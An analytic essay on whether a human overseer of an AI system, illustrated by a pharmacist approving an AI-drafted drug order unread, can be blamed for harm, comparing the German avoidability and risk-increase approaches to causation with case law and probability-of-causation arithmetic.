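# Blaming a human overseer of AI for harm that diligence might not have prevented

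## When a human overseer lapses: duty, causation and blame

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means assigning a person to watch an AI system or check its output, and to intervene when it errs. This overseer may review drug orders in a hospital, sit behind the wheel of a self-driving car or sign off the decisions of a public authority's software. Overseers sometimes lapse, failing to give the attention or take the steps the role requires. If the system errs during a lapse and someone is hurt, a court or an employer may want to blame the overseer for the injury. That blame is easy to justify when an attentive person would plainly have stopped the error, but much harder when attentive people often miss such errors, because then nobody can show that attention would have helped.

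Lawyers have two main approaches to cases where careful conduct might not have prevented the harm. Under the avoidability approach, a court attributes harm to a careless person only if it is proved, to the standard the court applies, that careful conduct would have averted it. Under the risk-increase approach, it does so if the carelessness raised the risk of harm above the permitted level, even if careful conduct might not have averted it. Courts and scholars developed both approaches in German criminal law, working from road accident cases.

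### An unread drug order

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to draft drug orders, and a pharmacist must approve each order before a nurse gives the drug. The system calculates a dose from a three-week-old kidney test. The patient's kidneys have worsened since then, so the dose is too high, but it looks ordinary on the screen. A pharmacist would have to open the patient's record and compare two dates to see the mistake. The pharmacist on duty approves the order in two seconds without reading it, and the drug injures the patient. Afterwards the hospital slips the same order into a batch and asks other pharmacists to check the batch carefully. Some catch the error and some do not.

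The pharmacist could only approve or reject the order. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) calls this "trivial monitoring" and distinguishes it from setups in which the human chooses among the system's options or works back and forth with it. An overseer who can only stop the system protects patients only by stopping errors, so the share of errors stopped is a fair measure of that protection.

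Whether the pharmacist had a duty and failed in it depends on the role. If the hospital required someone to read every order and left time for it, approving one unread is a lapse. If the hospital sent four hundred orders an hour to one screen, the fault may lie with whoever set that pace. Chiodo and colleagues warn that oversight often fails for reasons outside the human's control, and that the human can become a scapegoat. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, may explain a lapse without excusing it. None of this depends on the injury. The same pharmacist may have approved fifty correct orders unread that night, and each approval was the same lapse.

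Causation is a separate matter. The patient was injured after the pharmacist failed to read the order, but colleagues who read it carefully also missed the error, which is a reason to doubt that reading it would have prevented the injury.

It also has to be clear what the pharmacist is being blamed for. The hospital can discipline the pharmacist for approving orders unread. A legislature can make such conduct an endangerment offence, a crime of creating a danger, which requires no proof that the danger caused harm. Blaming the pharmacist for the injury is a more serious charge, and it requires first settling whether the failure to read the orders caused the injury.

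The US Supreme Court's *Burrage v. United States* (2014) shows how much punishment can depend on whether wrongdoing caused the harm. Marcus Burrage sold a gram of heroin to Joshua Banka, who took it along with several other drugs and died. The sale alone carried a sentence of up to twenty years, but twenty years becomes the minimum if death "results from" the use of the drug. Neither medical expert could say that Banka would have lived without the heroin, though one thought his death would have been "very less likely". The Court reversed the conviction on the count that included the death, but added that a seller in this position remains liable for the sale itself.

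### The but-for test and the lawful alternative

To decide causation, courts usually start with the but-for test, asking whether the harm would have happened without the conduct at issue. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), an asbestos case in the UK Supreme Court, Lord Phillips says that a claimant in a civil case must show that she would not have suffered the damage but for the defendant's wrongful conduct. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court read the same test into a criminal statute.

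The prosecution in *Burrage* had argued for a looser test, under which the heroin only had to contribute to the death. The US Supreme Court objected that nobody could say how large a contribution was enough, and asked whether it would suffice that a drug made death 50 percent more likely, or fifteen, or five. Supporters of the risk-increase approach face the same difficulty in saying how large an increase counts.

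Critics of the avoidability approach make the opposite complaint, that it narrows criminal liability for negligence too far. As German criminal lawyers apply the approach, the harm must have been avoidable with a probability bordering on certainty, and any doubt favours the accused (worksheet, University of Tübingen law faculty, 2025). The accused therefore goes free after making a plausible case that the harm might have happened anyway, and critics object that this is possible in too many cases. The pharmacist could make such a case by pointing to the colleagues who missed the error.

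The but-for test has a further complication when the conduct at issue is a failure to act, because the court has to imagine some careful conduct in its place. Lawyers call this the lawful alternative, and the choice of alternative can decide the case. The German criminal lawyer Ingeborg Puppe, in *Negligence and responsibility in German Road Traffic Law*, gives the example of a man who drives to work knowing that his left indicator is broken. While he waits at a junction, an inattentive driver runs into the back of his car and a passenger is hurt. The collision would still have happened if he had repaired the indicator, but not if he had taken the tram. Both alternatives would have been lawful, and nobody thinks his responsibility should depend on which one a judge happens to pick.

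Puppe complains that judges choose which alternative to compare the defendant's conduct with. Germany's Federal Court of Justice once tried a drunken driver who had kept to the speed limit of 100 km/h and killed a motorcyclist. He argued that he could not have avoided the crash even if sober, and no witness could contradict him. The court convicted him on the ground that a man that drunk should have driven more slowly, and that at a lower speed he could have avoided the crash. Puppe replies that the law does not permit a drunken man to drive even slowly, so the court should have compared his driving with driving sober.

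The pharmacist's case has the same weakness. Careful conduct might mean reading the order on the screen, which would probably not have exposed the old kidney test. Or it might mean opening the patient's record or recalculating the dose, which would almost certainly have exposed it. Estimating how often a diligent overseer catches such errors requires first defining diligence, and a vague job description leaves that definition to be settled after the injury.

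The but-for test also fails when two people's carelessness overlaps. Suppose a hospital stops an order only if two pharmacists both object, and both approve it unread. Each can truthfully say that reading it would have changed nothing, since the other had let it through, so under the test neither caused the injury. Courts face the same problem when two attackers independently inflict fatal wounds, and they generally hold both liable. Puppe goes further and would stop asking what would have happened otherwise. On her account, a careless feature of someone's conduct is a cause if it is a necessary part of a true and sufficient explanation of the harm. This works well for car accidents, where physical laws determine what follows from what. It helps less with a pharmacist, because no such law connects careful reading with noticing an old date, and careful reading only makes noticing it more likely.

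### How sure a court must be

In a civil claim, the injured patient must prove causation on the balance of probabilities, meaning that the lapse more likely than not caused the injury. Lord Phillips concedes in *Sienkiewicz* that this rule makes some defendants pay for damage they did not cause and lets others escape liability for damage they did. The rule is also all or nothing. In the House of Lords case *In re B (Children)*, Lord Hoffmann described a binary system "in which the only values are 0 and 1". The court treats a fact as having happened if the claimant proves it, and as not having happened otherwise. A patient therefore recovers in full by showing a 51% chance that the lapse caused the injury, but recovers nothing by showing a 49% chance.

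Criminal courts require far stronger proof. Judges in England and Wales tell juries to convict only if the prosecution has made them "sure" of guilt, and McKeown (2022), in *The Crown Court Compendium and the criminal standard of proof*, explains that they treat this as the same standard as proof beyond reasonable doubt. The courts disapprove of putting a percentage on this standard, but McKeown reports a study by Michael Zander that asked members of the public to do so. Three quarters wanted a probability of at least 90% before they would feel sure, while 5% would have accepted less than 70%. They were answering in the abstract, without hearing evidence or deliberating with other jurors.

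Newer work suggests that some jurors may set the bar higher still. McKeown, Keane and Stares surveyed 1,152 people eligible for jury service in *Comprehension of "sure" as the description of the criminal standard of proof* (2025). They discuss a new survey in *Are you sure?* (2026) and see a serious risk that jurors take "sure" to mean absolutely certain. A juror who did so could hardly ever convict an overseer under the avoidability approach, since even very careful people miss things. A figure of 95% is a convenient approximation of the criminal standard, but it is not a rule of law.

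### Catch rates and the attributable fraction

Some arithmetic shows how much the two approaches differ. Here, an AI system's error counts as harmful if it will hurt someone unless the overseer stops it. An overseer's catch rate is the share of harmful errors they stop in time, which is D for a diligent overseer and L for a lapsing one. A harmful error then leads to harm with probability 1 − D under a diligent overseer and 1 − L under a lapsing one.

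Suppose D is 0.7 and L is 0.2, and the system makes 1,000 harmful errors. A diligent overseer stops 700 and lets 300 through. A lapsing overseer stops 200 and lets 800 through. If diligence would have stopped everything that the lapsing overseer stopped and 500 errors more, then 500 of the 800 harms were avoidable and 300 would have happened anyway. The avoidable share is 500/800, or 62.5%. In general this share, the attributable fraction, is

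(D − L) / (1 − L).

When errors are harder to see, a diligent pharmacist might catch 30% of them (D = 0.3) and an inattentive one 10% (L = 0.1). The lapse then raises the chance of harm from 0.7 to 0.9, and the attributable fraction is 0.2/0.9, or about 22%. In most cases where harm follows a lapse, the patient would have been injured even if the pharmacist had been diligent.

A claimant or a prosecutor needs a catch rate, D, high enough for the fraction to exceed the standard of proof. With L at 0.2, the fraction exceeds one half only if D is above 0.6, because D − 0.2 must be more than 0.4. It exceeds 95% only if D is above 0.96.

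| D | L | Chance of harm, diligent | Chance of harm, lapsing | Attributable fraction | Upper bound without the "no prevention" assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 22% | 33% |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 62.5% | 87.5% |
| 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 95% | 100% |

The lapse raises the risk in every row. Under the risk-increase approach, a court can therefore attribute the harm each time if any increase above the level expected of a diligent overseer is enough. Under the avoidability approach, based on these rates alone, a civil claim fails in the top row and succeeds at 62.5%. A prosecution fails until the diligent overseer is close to perfect.

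The line at one half matches the "doubles the risk" test that Lord Phillips discusses in *Sienkiewicz*, because a fraction above one half means that the lapse more than doubles the risk. Enid Costello had died of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. Her employer, Greif, had added 18% to the asbestos she would have breathed in from the general environment. If risk rises in step with exposure, the chance that Greif's share caused the disease was 0.18/1.18, or about 15%. Greif argued that her daughter's claim therefore had to fail. The daughter won, because English law has a special rule for mesothelioma under which anyone who wrongfully made a "material increase in risk" is liable for the disease. This is a risk-increase rule in civil law, but judges created it for a disease whose mechanism medicine cannot trace.

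### What the fraction assumes

The attributable fraction equals the probability that the lapse caused the harm only under two assumptions. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, work out what can still be concluded without them. They define the probability of necessity as the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without an earlier event, given that both occurred. For the pharmacist, this is the probability that a diligent reader would have averted the injury, given that the pharmacist lapsed and the patient was injured.

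One assumption is that a diligent overseer never misses an error that a lapsing one would have caught. Tian and Pearl call this monotonicity, or "no prevention". It can fail, because a pharmacist absorbed in checking one figure may overlook another that a quick glance down the page would have picked up. Of the 1,000 errors in the earlier example, the diligent overseer stops 700 and the lapsing one stops 200, so 800 harms occur under the lapsing one. If all of those 200 are among the 700, diligence would have averted 500 of the 800 harms, or 62.5%. If none of them are, it would have averted 700, or 87.5%. So without the assumption, 62.5% is only a lower bound, and the true share may be anywhere up to 87.5%. If the two kinds of overseer caught errors independently of each other, the share would be 70%. For the harder errors, the range is 22% to 33%.

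These bounds are sharp, meaning that nobody can narrow them without more data or assumptions. The gap between them can matter to the verdict. With L at 0.2 and D at 0.5, the range is 37.5% to 62.5%, so a civil court cannot tell from the catch rates alone whether diligence would more likely than not have prevented the harm. The gap closes when the lapsing overseer catches nothing. A pharmacist who approves every order unread has an L of zero, so diligence cannot miss anything that the lapse would have caught, and the attributable fraction is D.

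The other assumption, exogeneity, is that lapses don't tend to coincide with errors that are unusually easy or hard to catch. In practice, they may well do so. Pharmacists may skip orders that look routine, and errors in those orders may be the hardest to see. Catch rates measured on a random mix of orders would then overstate the chance that a diligent check would have caught an error in a skipped order.

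Tian and Pearl use an invented lawsuit over a drug to show how badly this can mislead. In a trial that assigns the drug at random, 16 in 1,000 patients die with it and 14 in 1,000 without it, which suggests only a 12.5% chance that the drug caused any one death among those who took it. The claimant then produces records of patients who chose for themselves whether to take it. Of 1,000 who took the drug, 2 died, and of 1,000 who refused it, 28 died. The trial implies that 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if nobody had taken the drug. The 28 who refused it and died account for all of those deaths, so nobody who took the drug would have died without it. The drug therefore caused both deaths among those who took it, and the right answer is 100%. Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the numbers, but a catch rate from an experiment could be wrong about real lapses in the same way, in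 either direction.

### From many cases to one

Even accurate rates describe a group. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a guide for American judges, distinguishes general causation (whether an agent can cause a disease) from specific causation (whether it caused the disease in a particular person), and says epidemiology addresses the general kind. A batch test in the hospital has the same limit. It can establish that careful pharmacists catch 70% of such errors, but not whether this pharmacist, reading this order on that night, would have caught this one, which is what the injured patient needs to know. The official summary of *Sienkiewicz* (The National Archives, 2011) likewise states that epidemiological evidence alone "is not a satisfactory basis for making findings of causation".

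Part of the trouble is that one rate can cover very different cases. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 errors are glaring and 500 are subtle. A diligent overseer catches 95% of the glaring errors and 45% of the subtle ones, while a lapsing overseer catches 35% and 5%. The overall catch rates are still 0.7 and 0.2, so diligence would still have caught 62.5% of the errors the lapsing overseer missed. But that fraction is 92% for glaring errors and 42% for subtle ones. Because the pharmacist's error was subtle, a court that knew about the split would find for the pharmacist, even though the overall figure would have led it to find for the patient.

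Facts about the case can therefore help estimate the probability of causation, and statisticians have methods for using them. *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (2026) describes a breast-cancer study of 192 patients in which Kuroki and Cai bounded the probability that exposure is both necessary and sufficient for the outcome. Calculating bounds within groups of similar patients and then averaging them lowered the upper bound from 0.237 to 0.168, but the lower bound stayed at zero. The gain is modest, and there is no natural point at which to stop dividing cases into smaller groups. The hour, the drug and the pharmacist's experience may all matter, but each finer group contains fewer past cases from which to estimate a rate.

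Rates can still be useful in court. *Expert Evidence, "Naked Statistics" and Standards of Proof*, an article responding to *Sienkiewicz*, defends the view that a civil judge needs to believe only that causation is more likely than not, and need not believe outright that it occurred. Whether that belief is justified depends partly on the weight of the evidence. On that view, a rate of 62.5% from a dozen colleagues in one batch test is thin evidence. The same figure would carry more weight if the hospital's logs also showed that this pharmacist, when reading properly, had regularly caught doses based on old kidney tests.

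It may also be unclear whether there was a lapse. The pharmacist approved the order in two seconds, but may have read it on another screen first. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) handles such cases by multiplying the probability of causation by the probability that the exposure (here, the lapse) took place, given what is known. If it is 70% likely that the pharmacist never read the order, and 62.5% likely that such a lapse caused the injury, the chance that a lapse caused it is about 44%. A judge who follows Lord Hoffmann and settles one fact at a time would find the lapse proved, then causation, and hold the pharmacist liable.

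## The lorry driver and the drunken cyclist: where the two approaches come from

The German debate goes back to a road accident that the Federal Court of Justice considered in 1957. A lorry driver was overtaking a cyclist on a straight road at less than 30 km/h. He should have left a gap of 1 to 1.5 metres, but he left only 75 centimetres. The cyclist fell under the rear wheels of the trailer and died at the scene. He had 1.96 grams of alcohol per kilogram of blood, nearly four times the limit for German motorists today. Expert evidence indicated that a cyclist that drunk might well have been frightened by the lorry and swerved towards it. He would probably have died even if the driver had kept the proper distance.

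The court ruled that the driver was not guilty of negligent homicide. Nobody disputed that he had driven too close or that his lorry had killed the cyclist, but the prosecution could not prove that the cyclist died because the gap was too narrow. German lawyers cite the ruling as BGHSt 11, 1, its place in the court's official reports. It remains the standard authority for the avoidability approach.

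### How courts apply the avoidability approach

The accused's plausible case that the harm might have happened anyway must rest on concrete circumstances, as Heinrich (2025) explains in a worksheet for law students. The cyclist's drunkenness was such a circumstance. A general remark that accidents happen to careful drivers too would not have helped the lorry driver.

Heinrich gives the extreme example of a driver with a blood alcohol level of 2.0 per mille who drives through a town at 120 km/h, where the limit is 50. A drunken pedestrian lurches into the road from between two parked cars, and the driver kills him. The driver says that he would have killed the man even if driving sober and within the limit, and nobody can prove or refute this. Under the avoidability approach, a court must acquit the driver of negligent homicide.

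The accused can argue that the harm would have happened even if he had acted lawfully, but not that someone else would have done the same wrong in his place. TU Dresden has collected extracts from the leading judgments on this point, including one from the 1950s about an official who had applied for people to be taken into "protective custody" under the Nazis. They died in concentration camps. The trial court doubted that he had caused their deaths, since others would probably have sent them there without him. The Federal Court of Justice held that this completely misunderstood causation. On the trial court's reasoning, every member of a criminal organisation could escape liability by saying that another member would have stepped in.

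The court reasoned the same way in a later case about a psychiatric clinic. Staff had granted leave to a patient, who killed and injured several women. The trial court acquitted the staff because the patient could have broken out through poorly secured windows at any time. The Federal Court of Justice set the acquittal aside, holding that the leave was still a cause because the break-out never happened.

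Under the avoidability approach, a pharmacist who approves an AI system's drug order unread can argue in defence that they would have missed the error even if they had read the order, but not that the next pharmacist would also have approved it unread.

### Roxin's reply

In 1962 the German criminal lawyer Claus Roxin proposed a different test in an article on breach of duty and result in crimes of negligence. Under his test, a court first works out what conduct the law would have permitted in the situation. It then compares the danger of that conduct with the danger of what the accused did, and attributes the harm to him only if his conduct was more dangerous.

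Some invented figures show how this differs from the court's approach. Suppose that 90 out of 100 cyclists as drunk as this one die when a lorry passes at 75 centimetres, and 80 die when it passes at 1.5 metres. The driver raised the risk from 80% to 90%, so Roxin would convict him. The attributable fraction is only 10/90, or 11%, which is far too low to convict him under the avoidability approach.

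Roxin argues mainly from what the law permits. It lets lorries overtake cyclists, although some cyclists will die, because road traffic is useful and nobody can make it perfectly safe. That permission covers a driver who keeps the proper distance, even if he kills someone. In Roxin's view, a driver who passes at 75 centimetres cannot split the danger into a permitted 80% and a forbidden 10%, because he had no permission to pass that closely at all.

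The argument is less conclusive than it sounds. It shows why the driver cannot appeal to the permission, but his defence does not depend on it. He can admit that the whole manoeuvre was forbidden and still argue that following the rule would have changed nothing for the cyclist.

Roxin's supporters also have a practical argument. Heinrich says people must observe duties of care even when it is uncertain whether doing so will avert the danger. Under the avoidability approach, a breach can still carry other sanctions, but the threat of punishment for the harm disappears where the victim is most vulnerable. A drunken cyclist needs more room than a sober one, yet his drunkenness spares the driver that punishment. Similarly, the harder an AI system's errors are to see, the less a pharmacist who doesn't look for them has to fear being punished for the harm.

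### Does risk increase punish mere endangerment?

Many critics object that Roxin turns crimes of causing harm into crimes of endangerment. They say that if proof of a greater danger is enough to attribute a death to the defendant, then negligent homicide is really an offence of creating danger, with a heavier penalty when the victim happens to die.

Roxin's supporters can answer that homicide still requires that someone died and that the accused's act killed them. An endangerment offence requires neither. A lorry driver who passes twenty cyclists at a distance of 75 centimetres and hurts none of them has not committed homicide under any theory.

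This reply answers only part of the objection. Roxin requires that a death occur, but not that the carelessness made any difference to it. In the invented figures, 100 careless drivers kill 90 cyclists, 80 of whom would have died even with a proper gap (assuming that a wider gap never kills anyone a narrow one would have spared). Roxin would convict all 90 drivers of homicide. The critics are right that in 80 of those cases the carelessness added only danger.

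Acquitting all 90 drivers also has a drawback, because no driver answers for the deaths of the ten cyclists who died through carelessness. But criminal courts usually prefer wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions, and convicting all 90 would produce eight unfounded attributions for every sound one. The balance looks better for an overseer with an attributable fraction of 62.5%, but more than a third of the convictions would still rest on injuries that diligence would not have averted.

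### Convicting despite doubt

The other main objection is that the risk-increase approach violates the rule that doubt favours the accused, which German lawyers call *in dubio pro reo*. Nobody knows whether the cyclist would have survived if the driver had left a wider gap. The critics say a court that convicts anyway has resolved the doubt against the driver.

The force of this objection depends on the version of the approach. In Heinrich's version, someone who has considerably exceeded the permitted risk avoids liability only by proving with certainty that the harm would have occurred anyway. The objection succeeds against this version because it shifts the burden of proof to the accused. Roxin's own test does not need this shift. The prosecution has to prove that the driver raised the risk, and the court acquits if that is doubtful. The prosecution does not have to prove that the cyclist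 would otherwise have lived, so doubt about that cannot help the driver.

The disagreement therefore shifts to what the crime consists of. Leu (2022), in *Kritik der objektiven Zurechnung*, a Swiss thesis on how criminal law attributes harm to people, distinguishes two ways of understanding the dispute. It can be about how to handle difficulties of proof or about the substantive conditions for attributing a result. Roxin needs it to be about the substantive conditions. The wording of the German Criminal Code counts against him, since it punishes a person who causes death "through negligence". The natural reading is that the negligence must have caused the death, not just made it more likely.

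Puppe (2008) points out in *Die Lehre von der objektiven Zurechnung und ihre Anwendung* that the rule on doubt applies to facts, meaning claims that are true or false even if nobody can prove which. If natural laws do not fully determine human behaviour, there may be no fact about what someone would have done in a situation that never arose. Puppe's example is a doctor whom a colleague failed to call, but the point applies equally to a pharmacist who never read an order. There may be no fact about whether the pharmacist would have noticed the old kidney test.

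If so, the rule on doubt does not require an acquittal, but it does not follow that the court may convict. If the crime requires that diligence would have prevented the injury, and there is no fact that it would have, the prosecution has not established part of its case. Puppe's point gives a lawmaker a reason to adopt the risk-increase approach for cases involving human attention, where certainty is impossible in principle. It gives a court a weaker reason to read that approach into a statute that already requires causation.

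### Risk before and after the event

Supporters of the risk-increase approach also have to say which facts a court should use to measure the risk. The court could use only what a careful observer could have known as the lorry pulled out, or it could use everything that has since come to light, including the blood test.

If risk is measured beforehand, almost every breach of a sensible safety rule raises it, because such rules exist to reduce risk. The test then adds very little to the finding that the accused was careless. Suppose the pharmacist's order was wrong because a laboratory had swapped two blood samples, and nothing on the screen or in the patient's record could have revealed the mistake. Approving orders unread is generally dangerous, so the pharmacist still raised the risk as measured beforehand. Yet it would be strange to blame the pharmacist for this injury, since no amount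 of reading could have prevented it.

Measuring the risk afterwards avoids that result but creates a different problem. Each new fact brings the estimate closer to a yes or no on whether the cyclist would have survived. If we knew everything about his movements, and physical laws determined the rest, his chance of surviving a pass at 1.5 metres would have been either 0 or 1. A rise in risk would then mean that the wider gap would have saved him, which is the avoidability approach's test. Toepel (1992), in *Kausalität und Pflichtwidrigkeitszusammenhang beim fahrlässigen Erfolgsdelikt*, believes that a tenable risk-increase theory must give the same results as a test of whether the breach caused the harm, and that all apparent differences come from misunderstandings.

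That conclusion is more convincing for vehicles than for overseers. A court can learn afterwards that an error was a subtle one, which even diligent pharmacists often miss, but it cannot learn whether this pharmacist, checking diligently, would have noticed the date. If there was never a fact about that, even full knowledge would leave a probability between 0 and 1. So the two approaches can still differ when a court uses all the available hindsight. A reasonable compromise is to count everything later discovered about the error, and to treat whether a diligent overseer would have noticed it as a matter of probability.

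### Why few count every careless act

A small group of German scholars would drop the comparison with lawful conduct. Heinrich calls their position the pure causation theory and names Günter Spendel and Ekkehart Reinelt, who wrote in the 1960s, as supporters. On their view, a court should ask only whether the death would have happened without the careless act. The cyclist would not have died if the lorry driver had not overtaken him, so the driver is responsible. They think it is a mistake to imagine the driver overtaking carefully instead, because that never happened.

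They add that if careful and careless driving would both have killed the cyclist, the supposedly careful driving was unlawful too. Perhaps nobody should overtake a visibly swaying cyclist at any distance. That is a fair point in some cases, but it changes what the duty was. It does not show that breaking an irrelevant duty makes someone responsible for harm.

The theory has few supporters because people would be punished under it even when their carelessness was irrelevant to the harm. Heinrich notes that someone would be convicted even when the breach certainly did not raise the risk, and perhaps lowered it. The pharmacist would be responsible for the injury from the swapped blood samples, but would be acquitted under both the avoidability and the risk-increase approaches, at least if risk is measured afterwards.

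### Choosing the lawful alternative

The best-known dispute over a court's choice of lawful alternative concerns BGHSt 24, 31, in which a drunk driver killed a motorcyclist. The court compared the driver with an equally drunk one going more slowly.

The Federal Court of Justice confirmed this method on 6 December 2012. El-Ghazi describes the case in *Die rechtmäßige Alternative zur Trunkenheitsfahrt* (the lawful alternative to drunk driving). A man too drunk to drive was travelling along a main road at night at 40 to 50 km/h when he hit a pedestrian in dark clothes who had crossed unexpectedly. He argued that a sober driver could not have avoided the collision either. In relation to the collision, the regional court convicted him only of drunk driving. The Federal Court of Justice held that the comparison with a sober driver could not clear him of negligently causing injury. According to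 HRRS, an online journal of criminal case law, the Federal Court set the judgment aside and sent the case back for a new trial.

The court reasons that the comparison should begin when the critical traffic situation arises. By then the driver cannot become sober, but he can be driving at a speed that suits his slower reactions. Puppe objects that the law forbade him to drive at any speed. She adds in *Negligence and responsibility in German Road Traffic Law* that comparing him with someone who had not driven at all would not work either, because it would make him responsible for every accident on his journey, even one in which another car hit him while he was properly stopped.

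Puppe's clearest case against the method comes from Bavaria. A drunken man was driving on a motorway at 160 km/h, in the flow of traffic, when an overtaking car cut in too closely and touched his. He lost control and hit another car, and his passenger died. The Bavarian court accepted that a sober driver could not have kept control either, so the man's drunkenness had not caused the danger and the court did not convict him of endangering traffic through drunkenness. But it did convict him of negligent homicide, because someone that drunk should have been driving at no more than 80 km/h.

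Puppe argues that even if the law did set a speed limit of 80 km/h for drunken drivers, breaking it would require both being drunk and driving faster than 80. We need his speed to explain the skid, but not his drunkenness. The drunkenness that made his speed unlawful therefore played no part in the accident.

El-Ghazi defends the court. In his view, once the court has picked the breach to examine, that breach determines the lawful alternative. A drunken motorist may commit at least four breaches: drinking when he could foresee that he would drive, driving while unfit, failing to adapt his speed to his condition, and making a driving error just before the crash. If the charge concerns his speed, the court must imagine him driving at a speed suited to his condition and change nothing else. Critics who imagine him sober are testing whether the drinking caused the harm, which is a separate question.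 A driver who has broken the more basic duty not to drive must still adapt his speed, and if anything has more reason to do so.

El-Ghazi is right that an alternative must match a breach. But he says the choice among several breaches is purely a matter of expediency, so the freedom Puppe complains of still exists at an earlier stage. A prosecutor who cannot show that the drinking made a difference can base the charge on the speed instead.

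The same choice arises with an exhausted overseer. Suppose a pharmacist who has worked sixteen hours approves an order after a normal, brief look. A rested colleague who looked just as briefly would probably also have missed the old kidney test. A court following BGHSt 24, 31 could say that someone so tired should have worked far more slowly and opened every patient's record, and would then have caught the error. A court following Puppe would say that someone so tired should not have been checking orders at all. It would then compare the pharmacist with a rested one and find that the tiredness made no difference. The answer depends on whether the rules of the role create a separate duty to slow down when tired. If they do not, a court that invents one after the injury is applying a standard that did not exist when the pharmacist approved the order.

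### Two careless people who excuse each other

Puppe's other criticism is that the avoidability approach can let everyone off when two people have been careless. Her example is a driver who passed a stationary bus and killed a child who came out from behind it. German courts expected drivers to allow for people stepping out a little way to see past a bus, so a driver had to leave two metres of space or pass at walking pace. This driver did neither, and hit the child inside the two-metre strip. He said that the child had run out so carelessly that he would have hit the child even if he had left two metres. The court could not disprove this, so it acquitted him.

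Puppe then looks at the accident from the child's side. The child could have said, "If I had stepped out carefully and looked both ways, he would have hit me anyway, because he was driving too fast right beside the bus." If the driver's excuse is valid, so is the child's, and neither would be responsible for an accident that happened only because both were careless. Puppe calls this result absurd.

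Her solution is for courts to ask what would have happened if both people had been careful, rather than imagining only one of them careful. The child would have stopped to look, the car would have been two metres away, and nobody would have been hurt. If each person's mistake is also enough to explain the accident, both are responsible. She applies the same test to BGHSt 24, 31. The drunken driver was in effect blaming the motorcyclist's sudden appearance, and the motorcyclist could have blamed the driver's slow reactions in return. She therefore accepts the conviction, but not the court's reason for it.

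Sometimes the other person's carelessness is only hypothetical. Puppe describes a hospital patient who developed a fever and back pain after an appendix operation. The ward doctor did not take her complaints seriously and waited from Friday to Sunday instead of informing the senior doctor. On Sunday the senior doctor saw her condition but put off the necessary laboratory tests until Monday, when it was too late to save her. The trial court convicted both doctors. The Federal Court of Justice was not satisfied with the case against the ward doctor, because the senior doctor had been negligent on Sunday and might also have done nothing on Friday. In that case, an earlier call would not have saved her.

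This reasoning would excuse almost anyone who fails to call for help, since it is never certain what the other person would have done. Puppe argues that another person's real carelessness does not excuse one's own, so carelessness that never occurred certainly cannot. The court should assume that the senior doctor would have done his duty on Friday, even if there is evidence that he might not have. She reports that the Federal Court of Justice has since adopted this solution. It does not apply if the other person actually learned of the danger in some other way and failed to act.

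An overseer who should have reported a suspicious AI output to a supervisor but didn't would be in the ward doctor's position. The overseer could not defend this failure by showing that the supervisor had ignored earlier messages.

### Puppe's test and its limits

These criticisms lead Puppe to replace the but-for test. Puppe (1980), in *The Result and its Causal Explanation in Criminal Law*, uses an old example about an execution. The murder victim's father pushes the executioner aside and presses the button himself. The executioner would have pressed it at the same moment, so under the but-for test the father did not cause the death, even though he obviously did.

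German lawyers tried to rescue the but-for test by describing the result in more detail. A death at a particular place and time, and in a particular manner, has fewer possible alternative causes than a death described only as a death. Puppe answers that the added detail makes too many things count as causes. If a landslide has buried both tracks of a railway and a signalman switches a doomed train from one to the other, he changes the exact spot where the passengers die. He therefore caused their deaths under the detailed description, although he made nothing worse.

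To apply her own test, a court collects true facts that, together with general causal laws, are enough to explain the harm. It then deletes the careless feature of the accused's conduct and checks whether the explanation still works. It puts nothing careful in that feature's place, so it doesn't need to know what a more careful driver would have done. In the case of the car with the broken indicator, explaining the rear-end collision requires the car but not the indicator. In the bus case, it is enough that the child was within two metres of the bus and that a car was passing through that strip too fast to stop. Without the car's closeness and speed, the collision is unexplained.

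Besides causation, she requires that the rule the accused broke be generally suited to preventing accidents of that kind. She discusses a driver who sped through a village and, after passing the sign at its end, hit a cyclist at 83 km/h. His van was too weak to have reached that speed so soon if he had left the village at the permitted 50. Obeying the limit would therefore have prevented the crash, but only because of his weak engine, and the Bavarian court rightly refused to blame the speeding in the village. A pharmacist's case could go the same way. Suppose careful reading would have missed the error but delayed the order until after a change of shift, and the new nurse would have happened to question the dose. Careful reading would then have prevented the injury only by luck, through a delay that checking orders is not meant to cause.

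Much in Puppe's test depends on how the events are described, a weakness she herself identified in the rival theory. Suppose the drunken cyclist swerved two metres. If the explanation includes that distance, it does not need the fact that the lorry was 75 centimetres away, since a gap of 1.5 metres would also have been too small. But it is equally true that he swerved at least 75 centimetres. With that weaker statement, the narrow gap becomes necessary to explain the collision, and the driver's carelessness becomes a cause. The bus case relies on the same kind of choice, because the explanation leaves out how fast the child was running. Puppe can reply that the weaker description is true and sufficient, which is all she asks. But then the test seems to count a breach as a cause even where obeying the rule would certainly have saved nobody.

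The other limit is the lack of causal laws about human attention, which might seem to call for Roxin's solution. Puppe has long been sceptical of it. Her essay for a volume marking Roxin's seventieth birthday was titled *Brauchen wir eine Risikoerhöhungstheorie?* (2001) ("Do we need a risk-increase theory?"). But in 2008 she accepted the theory for one kind of case, where someone fails to call a helper who had no duty to help. A court cannot assume that the helper would have acted. It can find only that the victim lost a real chance of rescue, so attributing the harm requires the risk-increase approach.

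### A careless developer and a careless overseer

Both criticisms matter when an AI system's developer and its overseer have each been careless. Suppose the developer of the drug-order system knew that the system sometimes used old kidney tests but neglected to add a warning to the screen, and the pharmacist neglected to read the order. The invented figures below give the chance that a wrong dose reaches the patient.

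| | Pharmacist reads the order | Pharmacist approves it unread |
|---|---|---|
| Screen shows a warning | 2% | 100% |
| Screen shows no warning | 70% | 100% |

The patient was injured in the situation at the bottom right. The pharmacist correctly says that, without a warning, even a careful reader would probably have missed the error, since reading would have averted only 30% of such injuries. The developer says, also correctly, that a warning would have been useless because the pharmacist was not looking at the screen. Under the avoidability approach, each escapes blame by pointing to the other's failure, just like the driver and the child. Yet if both had done their jobs, they would have averted 98% of these injuries.

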